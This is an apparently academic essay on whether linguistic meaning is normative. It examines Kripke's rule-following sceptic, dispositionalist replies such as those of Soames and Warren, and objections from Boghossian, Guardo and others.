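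Normativists also draw on Gideon Rosen, who distinguishes correctness from the feature that makes something correct. A pianist who plays the right notes has played the *Moonlight Sonata* correctly. Calling her performance correct means that it had whatever feature makes a performance of that piece correct, which is more than a list of the notes she played. Whiting applies this to words. Calling a lime "green" is correct because it is true, but being correct is a further property. So correctness might be normative even if truth isn't.

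Rosen's distinction answers the claim that "correct" is just another word for "true", but it doesn't establish an obligation. A comedian who plays the sonata with wrong notes for a laugh plays it incorrectly, but she hasn't failed to do anything she ought to have done, since she never undertook to play it properly. Glüer and Wikforss add that once normativists grant that the basic relation between words and things isn't normative, they have to explain why a theory of meaning needs a normative notion of correctness.

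In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited* (2022), Boghossian takes a position in between. He now thinks correctness is *evaluative* but not prescriptive. To call something correct is to judge it against a standard without saying what anyone ought to do. For example, calling a false belief incorrect means that it is defective, but a thinker with misleading evidence may have believed just what she ought to have believed. Similarly, the owner's "135" fell short of the standard that "+" sets for answers, but it was still what the owner ought to have said.

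This seems to me the right description of her case, and it means that line 1 doesn't support the prescriptive objection. In *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, Ginsborg (2012) resists the choice between a prescription and a mere standard of truth. She defends an ought that gives the speaker no reason to use a word in a certain way but that can't be explained in terms of truth either.

### Belief instead of assertion

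In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Allan Gibbard takes Kripke to have noticed that what a word such as "plus" means already involves an ought about its use. Gibbard avoids the problem of the misleading speaker because the use he has in mind is what a speaker accepts in her own thinking, not what she asserts. The owner of the safe says "135" to the burglar while privately accepting that 68 + 57 = 125, which is what she ought to accept.

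Boghossian sets out Gibbard's main argument, which concerns the word "nothing". Nobody ought to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. This holds even if a demon will blow up the world unless you believe both, because Gibbard means an ideal ought, borrowed from the philosopher A. C. Ewing, that ignores such costs. He thinks the ought follows from what "nothing" means, and that it would make no sense to doubt it. To get from beliefs to words, he treats believing something, in many cases, as accepting a sentence of one's own language with the meaning it has there. (He makes these claims about the concept of meaning only, since he takes the property of meaning something to be a natural one.)

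This is a better answer to the case of the misleading speaker than Whiting's, because the speaker's desires no longer matter. She may want the burglar to believe that the sum is 135, but it would be odd to think she should therefore believe it herself.

Boghossian agrees that there is an ought here that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. He thinks it comes from belief, not from meaning. In his view, a belief is the kind of state that aims at truth, and an assertion isn't, which is why people can lie on purpose but can't simply decide to believe what they know to be false. If the ought came from the content "68 + 57 = 5", it should turn up wherever that content does. But a person may entertain the thought that 68 + 57 = 5 for as long as she likes without doing anything she ought not to do. Infants and many animals, moreover, have beliefs but no sentences, so the norms for belief can't all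 be norms for sentences. (Boghossian states the norm as "One ought to believe that p only if p." Read literally, this has the same weakness as Whiting's "only if" norm, so he must mean it as a prohibition on believing what is false.)

In *Obligations of Meaning*, Paul Horwich (2022) objects to a different step by asking how much a statement about meaning can tell us. If I tell an English speaker that our word "dog" means dog, she learns nothing about how to use it. If I tell her that Pierre's word "vrai" means true, she learns that Pierre should use "vrai" as we should use "true", but not how we should use "true". So the detailed oughts that Gibbard finds in a word's meaning don't seem to follow from statements about meaning alone.

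### An ought from outside

Horwich accepts that meaning matters to what people ought to do. Given what "dog" means, he says, we ought to make some effort not to apply it to cats. But an umbrella also matters to what we ought to do when it rains, and "umbrella" isn't a normative word. He says meaning has *normative import*, which he thinks he can explain without treating meaning itself as normative.

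His explanation starts with norms for our own words and extends them by translation. Suppose a foreign speaker writes "⊕" where we write "+":

1. We ought to accept "68 + 57 = 125" and not "68 + 57 = 5".
2. Her "⊕" means the same as our "+".
3. Words that mean the same ought to be used in the same way.
4. So she ought to accept "68 ⊕ 57 = 125" and not "68 ⊕ 57 = 5".

Line 1 already contains the ought and doesn't mention meaning. Line 2 only extends that ought to another language. Horwich compares this to extending "People should be treated with respect" to any creature with a mind like a person's, which wouldn't make having such a mind a normative matter.

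For a speaker answering a question in her own language, a general norm or aim of truth can do the same job:

1. By "+", she means addition.
2. 68 + 57 is 125.
3. So "125" is the only true answer she can give.
4. If she answers, she should answer truly.
5. So if she answers, she should say "125".

Only line 4 introduces an ought, and that ought can have several sources. She may want to tell the truth, or she may have a moral duty not to deceive the person asking. There may also be rules for making assertions, such as Timothy Williamson's rule that one must assert only what one knows. Wikforss argues that such rules belong to the act of asserting and not to the meanings of words. A true assertion can break some of these rules, and a false one can follow them. John Searle's sincerity rule, for example, forbids asserting what one doesn't believe. Someone who thinks that 68 + 57 is 135 but says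 "125" to deceive breaks this rule with a true answer, while the person who took the cow for a horse followed it and said something false.

This account also explains the case of the misleading speaker. When the owner of the safe faces the burglar, lines 1 to 3 are still true, but line 4 is false because she has no reason to answer him truly. Without line 4, line 5 doesn't follow. Line 4 is the only premise with an ought in it, so we don't have to suppose, as we do on Whiting's view, that an obligation remained and was outweighed.

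Verheggen would reject the comparison with umbrellas and rain because she thinks that meaning bears on oughts essentially. Castling in chess may be a closer parallel. A player who wants to castle must move her king and a rook in a certain way, because that is what castling is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that the difference is fundamental, which is that a speaker might not care whether what she says is correct, just as a walker might not care whether she gets wet. Even if Verheggen is right to reject the comparison, her point doesn't obviously count against dispositional accounts of meaning. If meaning addition by "+" consists in having certain dispositions, then those dispositions also bear on every meaningful use of "+".

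### Putting a disposition in place of meaning

Could a disposition replace meaning in the derivation? Let D be whatever disposition the dispositionalist's best theory picks out. For Horwich, it would be the basic tendency that explains the rest of the speaker's use of "+". Line 1 becomes:

1*. She has disposition D with respect to "+".

Line 3 no longer follows, because nothing yet connects D with addition. The dispositionalist has to add a link:

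Link: anyone who has D with respect to "+" means addition by it.

With the link in place, the derivation works as before, and the ought still comes from line 4. So the fact that D doesn't oblige anyone to do anything is no reason to keep it out of line 1. If Horwich is right, meaning addition doesn't oblige anyone to do anything either, and we still allow it there.

Horwich also thinks that a tendency can explain what someone accepts in a way that an obligation can't. Part of the reason the owner of the safe accepts "68 + 57 = 125" is that she means addition by "+". A basic tendency to use "+" in a certain way could explain why she accepts it. The fact that she *ought* to accept it doesn't explain why she does, any more than the fact that people ought to pay their debts explains why a particular person paid hers. So if what she means helps explain what she accepts, that is some reason to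 identify what she means with a tendency rather than an obligation.

The weak point is the link between D and addition, because Kripke's sceptic will ask why D goes with addition and not with quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the challenge in terms of principles that assign meanings to dispositions. One principle assigns addition to a speaker with D, another assigns her quus, and we can't tell which is right just from the fact that she has D. Horwich's translation argument doesn't avoid the challenge, because its opening line uses our own "+", and the sceptic also doubts what we mean by that. But this dispute is about which answers are correct, and the dispositionalist would face it even if nobody had supposed that meaning implies an ought.

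## Would a normative fact have to be more than a disposition?

Normativists hold that anyone who means addition by "+" ought, for that reason alone, to answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57. If they are right, it may seem that meaning addition can't consist in having certain dispositions, because dispositions don't seem to oblige anyone to do anything.

Scott Soames gives a reason to resist this inference in *Skepticism about Meaning* (1997). Soames thinks the sceptic's argument as a whole depends on an ambiguity in the word "determine". The same ambiguity affects the claim that no "should" follows from a disposition.

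### Soames's version of the argument

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, quotes Soames's reconstruction. Restated for a speaker who has used "+" in the past, it runs:

P1. If it was a fact that she meant addition by "+", either (i) non-intentional facts determined it, such as her past calculations, the algorithms she followed and her dispositions to use "+", or (ii) it was a primitive fact, which non-intentional facts did not determine.

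P2. Non-intentional facts of those kinds did not determine that she meant addition, or anything else, by "+".

P3. What she meant by "+" was not a primitive fact.

C1. So there was no fact that she meant addition, or anything else, by "+".

C2. By the same reasoning, nobody has ever meant anything by any word, and nobody does now.

A non-intentional fact is one we can state without saying what anyone means, believes or intends. Pinto (2001) explains in *Dispositionalism and Meaning Skepticism* that Soames allows mental images and sensations to count, provided that nobody assumes in advance what they represent.

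The argument is valid if "determine" means the same thing in every line. P1 leaves two possibilities, P2 rules out (i), and P3 rules out (ii). But C2 is incredible and apparently self-refuting, so Soames looks for a mistake in the argument.

### Two kinds of determination

Some facts determine others *a priori*, which means anyone who knew the determining facts could work out the rest by reasoning from the concepts alone. If you know that Tom is 180 cm tall and Sue is 170 cm, you can work out that Tom is taller without seeing either of them.

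*Necessary* determination requires only that the determining facts cannot hold without the determined facts. A glass cannot contain H₂O without containing water, though people drank water for thousands of years before anyone could know this. Kripke himself made the distinction famous in *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave in 1970, where he argued that a statement can be necessarily true even if nobody could discover its truth by reasoning alone.

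If determination is a priori throughout the argument, P2 is plausible. Emma is an ordinary adult who adds competently, and it is doubtful that a stranger could deduce from a complete list of her dispositions alone that she means addition. But P3 then becomes the claim that what Emma means can be deduced from non-intentional facts of some kind, and Kripke gives no reason to believe that. Soames remarks in a note that people are rightly convinced that they know what their own words and their neighbours' words mean. That conviction doesn't include the belief that they deduce these meanings from physical truths, and they almost certainly don't.

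He compares the case with genetics. Perhaps nobody could deduce that genes are made of DNA from physical truths and the definitions of words, but this wouldn't be a reason to doubt that there are genes. (He isn't certain of the example, because he isn't certain that no suitable definitions exist.)

If the argument uses necessary determination throughout, P3 becomes plausible. It is then the claim that two people couldn't be alike in every non-intentional respect, including their histories and surroundings, and still mean different things by "+". But to defend P2, the sceptic now has to show that Emma could have had a double with the same calculations, algorithms and dispositions who didn't mean addition. He has shown at most that nobody can deduce what Emma means from those facts. That doesn't make the double possible, just as our ancestors' ignorance of chemistry didn't make it possible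 to have H₂O without water.

The argument looks strong because each premise is plausible on one of the two readings. If we read P2 as a claim about what anyone could deduce and P3 as a claim about what is possible, both look true. But P1 then omits the possibility that Emma's dispositions fix what she means in every possible case even though nobody could deduce it from them. Ruling out (i) and (ii) therefore doesn't establish C1.

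### Pinto's objections

Pinto thinks Soames has divided a single problem into two. He reads Kripke as requiring one fact that both constitutes what a speaker means and justifies her beliefs about what she means, so a candidate that fails either test is no answer. Soames admits that dispositions probably fail the second, epistemological test, and Pinto takes this admission to be enough to rule them out.

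If Kripke were entitled to the epistemological test, it would be enough to show that a speaker can't use her dispositions to justify her response. But C1 is the claim that there is no fact about what she meant, and a fact can exist even if she can't use it to justify herself. So Pinto needs a separate argument that a fact can constitute meaning only if it justifies the speaker.

Pinto's other objection concerns *supervenience*. Meaning supervenes on non-intentional facts if it cannot differ unless those facts differ. According to Pinto, Soames relies on supervenience to show that non-intentional facts necessarily determine meaning, but some kinds of supervenience are too weak for this. On Donald Davidson's version, as Pinto presents it, two people who are physically alike must be mentally alike only as long as we keep our present procedure for ascribing mental states. Pinto gives the example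 of pain and the firing of certain nerve fibres. Even if people are in pain exactly when those fibres are firing, this could be true in our world and false in others. He thinks necessary determination would need something like a definition of pain in terms of nerve fibres.

He is right that a perfect match in the actual world isn't enough. But he asks too much when he requires something like a definition, since "water" and "H₂O" aren't synonyms and there still can't be H₂O without water. The objection also doesn't save the sceptic's argument. If meaning supervenes on non-intentional facts only in a weak sense, then P3, read as a claim about necessity, is unsupported too, and the argument lacks another premise it needs.

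To expose a gap in the sceptic's argument, Soames needs only the possibility that dispositions fix what a speaker means. Pinto reports that he goes further and expects a rich enough set of dispositions to fix it, including dispositions to check and revise one's work, to insist on a single answer to each question and to seek agreement with other people. Such a set might distinguish Ann, who forgets to carry but would correct herself if someone pointed out the mistake, from a speaker who means addition without carrying. But Soames also says in a note that he suspects Kripke's normativity arguments will require factors beyond dispositions.

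### An ought that nobody could derive

Soames distinguishes two requirements about normativity, one for each kind of determination. In Pinto's report, they come to this:

On an epistemic reading, a fact determines a priori that a speaker means addition only if knowing that fact would, in principle, give her a sufficient basis to conclude that she ought to answer "125" to "68 + 57".

In the metaphysical sense, a fact necessarily determines that a speaker means addition only if she ought to answer "125" to "68 + 57" in every possible case in which the fact holds.

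Dispositions probably don't meet the epistemic requirement. Emma could know everything about her own dispositions and still have no idea whether her latest answer was correct. They may meet the metaphysical one all the same. With D again standing for the dispositions in the dispositionalist's best theory, the reasoning is:

1. In every possible case in which Emma has D, she means addition by "+".
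2. In every possible case in which Emma means addition by "+", she ought to answer "125".
3. So in every possible case in which Emma has D, she ought to answer "125".

The dispositionalist believes line 1, and the normativist believes line 2. If both are true, so is line 3, even if nobody could derive the ought from a description of D. A normativist who rejects line 3 therefore has to reject line 1. But she needs an independent reason to think line 3 is false before she can use its falsity as evidence against dispositionalism.

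Kripke's objection needs such a reason for its second premise, that if a speaker is disposed to answer "125", it follows at most that she will, not that she should. "Follows" is ambiguous in the same way as "determine". If the premise means that nobody could *deduce* from her disposition what she should say, it is probably true, but it is consistent with line 3. If it means that someone could have D without being obliged to answer "125", it contradicts line 3, and we haven't yet seen an argument for it.

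A man's duty not to steal doesn't depend on his dispositions, since he would have it even if he were a habitual thief. A speaker's duties with "+", by contrast, depend on what she means by it, and that may depend on dispositions. If a community had always been disposed to answer "5" when either number was 57 or more, and to correct anyone who said otherwise, its members might well have meant quus by "+". In that case, "5" would be the answer they ought to give.

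The dispositionalist can say that meaning addition is a tendency, and that Emma's obligation comes with it, without saying that the obligation is itself a tendency. Giving birth is a useful comparison. It is a biological event, and a biologist could describe it completely without mentioning any obligation. If parents ought to look after their children, a woman who has just given birth has an obligation that she didn't have yesterday, but we don't conclude that giving birth must be more than a biological event.

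The ought in this example does come from a moral principle about parents and not from biology. Soames likewise says that whether you should apply a word such as "fossil" depends partly on a general presumption that you should speak the truth. Once that presumption is spelled out, lines 2 and 3 are both about what Emma ought to answer *if she ought to speak truly*, and the step from 2 to 3 works as before.

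### A normative concept of a natural property

A normativist might reply that we can see an "ought" in the claim that Emma means addition but not in a list of her dispositions, so the two must be about different things.

Boghossian doubts that meaning is normative in the strict sense, and he thinks that even if it were, this reply would show only that the *concept* of meaning isn't the concept of a disposition. A concept is a way of thinking of something, and people can think of one property in two ways. A utilitarian, for example, may hold that for an act to be good is just for it to produce the greatest happiness, yet admit that "good" and "produces the greatest happiness" express different concepts. Even if she is right, someone who asks, "This act would produce the most happiness, but is it good?" isn't confused about English.

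Someone can sensibly ask, "Emma is disposed to say '125', but should she?" Someone who has never studied chemistry can likewise ask, "This is H₂O, but is it water?" That these questions make sense shows that we have two concepts in each case, but not whether those concepts pick out one property or two.

Gibbard thinks that the meaning of a word involves an ought about what to accept, but he distinguishes the concept of meaning from the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* quotes his slogan from 2012, "the concept of meaning is normative, whereas the property of meaning is natural". He combines it with *expressivism*, roughly the view that saying what someone ought to do expresses an attitude or a plan rather than reporting a further kind of fact. On a view like this, the normative element belongs to what we are doing when we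 say that Emma means addition. It doesn't have to be part of Emma's state, which can consist of her dispositions.

Baker, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, argues that our intuitions about the word "meaning" give no evidence that the concept is normative. One of his tests comes from R. M. Hare, who imagined a missionary among cannibals who use a word to commend people, as we use "good", but apply it to those who collect the most scalps. We naturally translate the word as "good" and take the cannibals to disagree with the missionary about who is good. If they instead applied a word for a liquid to petrol, we would conclude that the word didn't mean "water". Baker reports that similar thought experiments about "meaning" don't produce the intuition of disagreement that "good" does. If he is right, a dispositionalist about meaning has even less to explain.

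Hattiangadi made much the same point about umbrellas as Horwich. Liebesman quotes her as saying that a theory of rain doesn't have to accommodate the fact that she ought to carry an umbrella. On Gibbard's view, a theory of the property of meaning doesn't have to accommodate an ought either. So his view gives no support to anyone who hopes to refute dispositionalism by showing that meaning is normative, even though he agrees with them that an ought is part of the concept of meaning.

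The comparison with utilitarianism does not establish dispositionalism, however. Nobody should believe that goodness is the production of happiness just because the two concepts *could* pick out one property. Chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, since the behaviour of H₂O molecules explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. The dispositionalist needs similar evidence that some set of dispositions does what meaning does, and Boghossian thinks there can be none.

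### Does meaning explain the disposition?

He finds "an important kernel of truth" in the claim that meaning is normative. Meaning dog by "dog" helps to explain why a speaker applies the word to a beagle and not to a cat, though it doesn't by itself ground an ought. So far, this is compatible with dispositionalism, because dispositions can also explain what people do. A cautious person's aversion to risk, for example, can explain why she turned down an investment.

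But suppose that Emma looks at "68 + 57", finds herself disposed to say "125", and for some reason keeps quiet. She has given no answer, so there is no answer to explain. She did have the disposition, and part of the explanation is that she means addition by "+". From this Boghossian constructs what he calls the Argument from Explanation:

1. Emma's meaning addition by "+" helps to explain her disposition to answer "125".
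2. Nothing explains itself.
3. So her meaning addition isn't her disposition to answer "125".

The argument applies even to a dispositionalist who distinguishes concepts from properties and presents the claim that meaning is a disposition as a scientific discovery. If water is H₂O, then we can explain anything by saying that something is H₂O that we can explain by saying that it is water. Likewise, if meaning addition were a disposition, the disposition should explain whatever meaning addition explains.

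This is a good argument against identifying what Emma means with her disposition to answer this one sum. It works almost as well against identifying what she means with all her dispositions to answer sums. Those include the disposition we want to explain, so citing them would be like explaining why one coin is in my pocket by saying that all of these coins are.

The dispositionalist does better to pick a disposition that gives rise to the others. Emma is disposed to add the figures in each column, write down the last digit and carry the rest. Those dispositions explain why she is disposed to say "125". The explanation isn't circular, because the disposition to carry out the steps is different from the disposition to give the answer. Horwich's basic tendency could explain other dispositions in the same way.

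Boghossian could then ask what explains Emma's disposition to carry, and suggest that it is again the fact that she means addition. This is less convincing, because she learned to carry at school, and that training and the present state of her brain seem to explain the disposition. It is hard to see what her meaning addition would contribute to that explanation, unless we already assume that meaning addition is something separate.

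Another response is to claim only that meaning supervenes on dispositions, rather than that it is identical to them. Boghossian concedes that his argument doesn't threaten this weaker view, which doesn't require dispositions to explain whatever meaning explains. He also gives a second reason to think the identity claim is too strong. Rest and quiet may help us add without mistakes, but other creatures could add best in a noisy room with harsh lighting and no sleep. If meaning addition were the same thing as being disposed to give the right answers when rested and undisturbed, these creatures couldn't mean addition. Supervenience avoids this problem because different dispositions can fix the same meaning in different creatures.

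Even if Emma's dispositions necessarily determine what she means, that doesn't by itself show that meaning *consists in* dispositions. Her dispositions also necessarily determine that 7 is prime, but only because 7 is prime in every possible case. They have nothing to do with why it is prime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial whether supervenience is enough for metaphysical explanation, and that the stronger relation philosophers call *grounding* may be needed. A dispositionalist who claims that dispositions ground meaning can't also use meaning to explain those same dispositions, because that would be circular. She still has to separate the basic dispositions, which ground what Emma means, from the particular dispositions explained by that meaning.

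### Sums that nobody could do

Boghossian's other reply is meant to defeat even supervenience. He argues that if only natural facts fix what we mean, what we mean is indeterminate. The argument develops Kripke's finitude objection. For a sum too long for anyone to take in, addition requires a different answer from rivals such as skaddition. Emma isn't disposed to give either answer, so it is unclear how her dispositions could make one of them correct.

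Simon Blackburn suggested that even ordinary objects have infinite dispositions. A glass, for example, is disposed to break if struck at any of infinitely many places and angles. Boghossian agrees about the glass but denies that Emma is like it. Given what a glass is, someone can strike it at any of those places and angles. But Emma can't respond to a sum unless she can grasp the numbers, and nothing about a human being guarantees that she can grasp them all.

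C. B. Martin and John Heil point out instead that something can block a disposition without removing it. A glass packed to stop it breaking when dropped is still fragile. Perhaps Emma's short life blocks her dispositions in the same way. But Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird reply that in standard cases the obstacle is outside the object, whereas the limits on Emma's powers are part of her. Asking what she would say if she were much cleverer doesn't help either. A Volkswagen Golf isn't disposed to overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley just because it would do so with a Ferrari engine.

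A more promising proposal separates a method from the resources for carrying it out. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape for storing symbols and a table of rules for changing them. The table determines which function the machine computes, however short the tape is. Emma's disposition to add column by column might correspond to the table, and her memory and lifespan to the tape. She treats the third column as she treats the second, and would treat the three-thousandth the same way if she reached it.

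Boghossian answers that we still have to say which rules a piece of brain embodies, given that it will eventually break down. He takes an example from Edward Stabler. A plain wire puts out as many electrical pulses as it receives, so it seems to compute the function that gives back whatever number you put in. Suppose it fails after the 57th pulse. Then it fits another function equally well:

Bent(x) = x, if x is less than 58

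Bent(x) = 0, otherwise

We count conducting as the wire's normal operation, so we say that it computed the simple function and then broke. According to Boghossian, that choice reflects what a designer wanted from the wire, and no designer settles what counts as normal for Emma's brain. Evolution doesn't settle it either, since it is hard to see how natural selection could favour any particular response to numbers that no human could take in.

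The dispositionalist can say that the wire's failure differs from its earlier behaviour regardless of what anyone wanted. The wire passed on 57 pulses because it was made of metal, and an intact wire of the same metal would pass on a 58th. Its breaking has a different cause. Likewise, one set of facts about Emma explains how she deals with each column, and another explains why she eventually dies. To compute a function like Bent, she would need a disposition to do something new at a certain length, but she has none and only stops. This reply succeeds only if the dispositionalist can explain, without mentioning what Emma means, why stopping counts as interference with her method and not as part of it. The difference between the causes is only part of that explanation.

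She can also complain that Boghossian is demanding an explanation where none is due. Supervenience requires only that dispositions fix meaning, not that anyone can explain how. Boghossian grants that explanations have to end somewhere, but says that we can sometimes just see that one set of facts doesn't determine another. He compares this to Timothy Williamson's view that there is an exact number of hairs below which a person is bald. Many people find it incredible that our use of the word "bald" could settle such a number. The comparison is weaker if Emma has a method. Nothing in our use of "bald" favours one number of hairs over the next, whereas her way of treating each column seems to favour addition over a function that changes at some enormous number.

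Even if Boghossian is right that Emma's dispositions don't decide between addition and these rivals, all the candidates give the same answer to every sum she can do. "125" is the correct answer to 68 + 57 on each one, so if meaning carries an ought, she ought to say "125" whichever we say she means. The indeterminacy affects only sums too long for anyone to answer, and if ought implies can, nobody is obliged to answer those.

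## Must a meaning fact tell a speaker what to do?

Kripke wanted the fact that constitutes a speaker's meaning to do more than make "125" the correct answer to 68 + 57. He wrote (p. 11) that the "directions" for what the speaker should do in each case must somehow be "contained" in that fact. Otherwise the sceptic can still call her answer arbitrary.

A fact can "contain" the right answer either by making it right or by being something a person can consult to find it. Suppose the code of a safe is 125. The position of the wheels inside the lock makes 125 the right code, and a note in the owner's desk gives the code to anyone who reads it. Nobody consults the wheels, and the owner could burn the note without changing the code. Similarly, some fact about a speaker might make "125" the right answer even though she could not consult that fact. A dispositionalist can then say that her theory describes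 a fact of this kind, so it is no objection that the speaker cannot consult it.

For this reply to work, dispositions must do what the wheels do, even when the speaker gets a sum wrong. Jared Warren tries to show that they can in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). "Kripkenstein" is a nickname for the Wittgenstein of Kripke's book. In *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021), Guardo rejects Warren's theory but thinks that examining it can reveal the current state of the whole debate.

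### Warren's theory

According to Warren, a speaker means addition by "+" if and only if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations.

A speaker's dispositions have to cover sums that she couldn't finish in a lifetime, and Warren breaks these into steps. Most people can't say straight off that 1,091 + 2,906 is 3,997, but they get there by adding 1 and 6, then 9 and 0, and so on. Guardo imagines a man who adds so slowly that he would be dead by the fourteenth step of a sum with fifteen-digit numbers. He is still disposed to do each step by itself. Warren calls this a *composite* disposition to give the sum.

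The conditions in the definition are meant to deal with mistakes. A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. For example, she isn't drunk or exhausted, and the air contains no mind-altering chemicals. The sceptic might ask why oxygen doesn't count as interference, since people would add differently without it. Berg (2025) explains in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* that Warren appeals to the situations in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which contained oxygen.

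A disposition is *general* if the speaker manifests it in the overwhelming majority of situations of some kind, which leaves room for the occasional slip. The remaining condition is that it be *stable*. In Berg's version, an answer is stable if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as the number of independent attempts increases. Some made-up figures show how much this requires. Suppose Emma and Fay each attempt 68 + 57 over and over in normal situations, with these results:

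| Attempts | Emma's wrong answers | Fay's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 (4%) | 2 (2%) |
| 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) | 20 (2%) |
| 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 200 (2%) |

Emma's disposition is stable if her error rate keeps falling towards zero, but Fay's isn't, because her error rate stays at 2%. This is an odd result, since someone with a constant 2% chance of slipping can surely mean addition.

The theory does better with Guardo's version of the condition, on which an answer is stable if repeated checking tends to produce it again. Suppose Fay does the sum three times and accepts whatever answer she gets at least twice. If her slips are independent, the chance that she doesn't accept "125" is about 0.12%. If she does the sum five times, the chance that "125" isn't the majority answer is below 0.01%. So the answer she settles on after enough checking is almost always the sum.

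Suppose Emma answers "124" when she is sober and well rested. She still has her disposition to give the sum, so she still means addition, and "124" is incorrect because it isn't the sum. In a passage that Berg quotes, Warren says much the same about a man who forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long problem. The man is adding incorrectly rather than correctly computing some other function, because in normal situations he has a stable and general disposition to carry the 1 at that step.

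The theory therefore allows what a speaker says to differ from what she would nearly always say in good conditions. This gives the dispositionalist at least one sense in which Emma *should* have said "125", namely that her own settled use of "+" makes that answer correct.

Warren turns to normativity after discussing finitude and error. According to Guardo, Warren gives two replies to a passage from Boghossian's 1989 paper. The first seems to be that the dispositions in Warren's theory matter because they yield the right answers. The second considers a more demanding reading of the passage, but Warren seems to think that if he has solved the problems of finitude and error, he can take it for granted that dispositions to use "+" explain what "+" means. Guardo is a critic, so his summary may be uncharitable, but it identifies the assumption he goes on to attack.

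### Directions that someone has to read

If Warren is right, a speaker's dispositions determine which answers are correct, but they don't give her anything to consult. Has he then met Kripke's demand?

Kripke's wording supports both interpretations. Directions that "determine" what a speaker should do could fix the correct answer without guiding her, like the wheels of the safe. But he also says that the fact must in some sense show how she is justified in answering "125", which suggests that it must guide her, like the note. Some commentators read him in this second way.

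Kripke's own sceptic gives a reason not to require that a meaning-constituting fact be an instruction. He can reinterpret any instruction the speaker cites, as he did with "count", even a rule engraved on her mind "as on a slate". So if a meaning-constituting fact had to be an instruction, it would have to be one that nobody could misinterpret, and the sceptic has argued that there is no such instruction.

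Barry Stroud and John McDowell, neither of whom is a dispositionalist, reject the demand for this sort of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stroud calls the paradox "an expression of an unsatisfiable demand". The sceptic wants facts that a person could recognise without already understanding a language, and rules for what it is correct to say given those facts. But she would have to understand the rules to use them, so her ability to understand anything couldn't come from them. Stroud blames the assumption that something must instruct the speaker in how to use her words.

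McDowell blames the assumption that whatever a person has in mind needs interpretation before anything can accord or conflict with it. If that were true, every interpretation would need another, and the sceptic would win. McDowell therefore denies that understanding a word always involves interpreting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the underlying difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

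1. Meaning plus by "+" must guide the speaker in using it.
2. It is possible to interpret a state of meaning in more than one way.
3. Nothing that is open to more than one interpretation can guide anyone.

McDowell's position suggests rejecting claim 2. But the entry points out that anyone who rejects claim 2 or 3 still has to explain what guidance is, since claim 1 remains. A dispositionalist can reject claim 1 instead. She then doesn't have to explain guidance, but she has to accept that a speaker could mean addition by "+" without being guided by that meaning at all. Some philosophers will find that as hard to believe as the sceptic's conclusion.

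Warren can't easily rely on Stroud and McDowell for support. Stroud thinks that we can't explain meaning "from outside", without assuming that the people we are describing already mean or understand something, and Warren is trying to do exactly that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a reply to Stroud that applies to anyone who hopes to dismiss the sceptic by denying that a meaning fact must give instructions. The sceptic can drop his demand for an instruction and ask only what makes some uses of a word correct and others incorrect. In the safe example, someone who never wanted a note can still ask what makes 125 the code.

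McDowell might say that this question seems urgent only to someone with a confused picture of meaning. Warren can't say that, because his theory is an answer to the question. So the distinction between wheels and notes settles less than it first seemed to. Warren's theory is at least the right kind of answer if Kripke was asking what makes "125" correct, but if he was asking what guides the speaker, it replaces his question with an easier one. That is legitimate if the demand for guidance was a mistake, but Stroud and McDowell show only that guidance can't always come from something that needs interpreting. There may be other kinds of guidance, and a speaker may need some justification of her own for saying "125".

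### Could the same disposition fit another function?

Emma has the disposition that Warren describes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she could have it whether she means addition and is answering correctly or means some function like quus and is answering incorrectly. The entry argues that to rule out the second possibility, Warren would have to describe normal situations in a way that ensures Emma means none of the infinitely many rivals to addition. It is hard to see how he could do this without adding that she means addition, which would make the theory circular.

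Warren replies that the objection treats what Emma means as a further fact, which could vary while her disposition stayed the same. On his theory, having the disposition *is* meaning addition, so there is no second possibility to rule out. Similarly, a chemist who says that water is H₂O doesn't have to describe H₂O in a way that rules out its being some other liquid. But this reply helps only if we have a reason to connect the disposition with addition, and the sceptic can connect it with something else.

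In Berg's example, someone who *temporally quadds* follows quus on every attempt whose number is prime (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and adds on all the others. Suppose Emma answers "125" every time. If she means temporal quaddition, her answers on the prime-numbered attempts are wrong. But primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so her error rate would fall from 25% over the first hundred attempts to 16.8% over the first thousand and about 7.8% over the first million, and it would keep falling towards zero. Her answers therefore meet the stability condition for temporal quaddition as well as for addition. Berg argues that the same method shows that the condition of generality fails too.

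The obvious repair, saying that Emma means whichever function best fits her answers, brings back the error problem. If she always gives the sum, addition fits perfectly and temporal quaddition doesn't. But suppose she slips on her fortieth attempt and says "124". A function that gives 124 on that attempt and agrees with addition on all the others fits her answers better than addition does, and if she meant that function, her slip would be correct.

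A dispositionalist would like to say that these rivals are artificial. David Lewis defended a version of this thought in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. Quadding, unlike adding, means doing something different when the numbers get big, so quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". On his view, if several functions fit what a speaker does, she means the most natural one.

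This would exclude temporal quaddition without mentioning what Emma means. But Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could apply both to the properties in laws of nature and to mathematical functions. Warren would also have to give up the view that dispositions alone fix what a speaker means, though he wouldn't have to accept that meaning must tell anyone what to do.

### Why those dispositions?

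Suppose Warren can rule out the rivals, and his theory implies that Emma means addition. Guardo thinks there is still a problem, and he presents it in his Privilege Argument, which develops remarks by Boghossian and Hattiangadi. Emma is disposed to answer "125" when she is clear-headed. She may also be disposed to answer "5" when she is on LSD. She has both dispositions now, just as someone can be disposed to do a favour if asked politely and to refuse if asked rudely. Warren says that only the clear-headed disposition bears on what she means, and Guardo asks why that disposition should count when the other does not.

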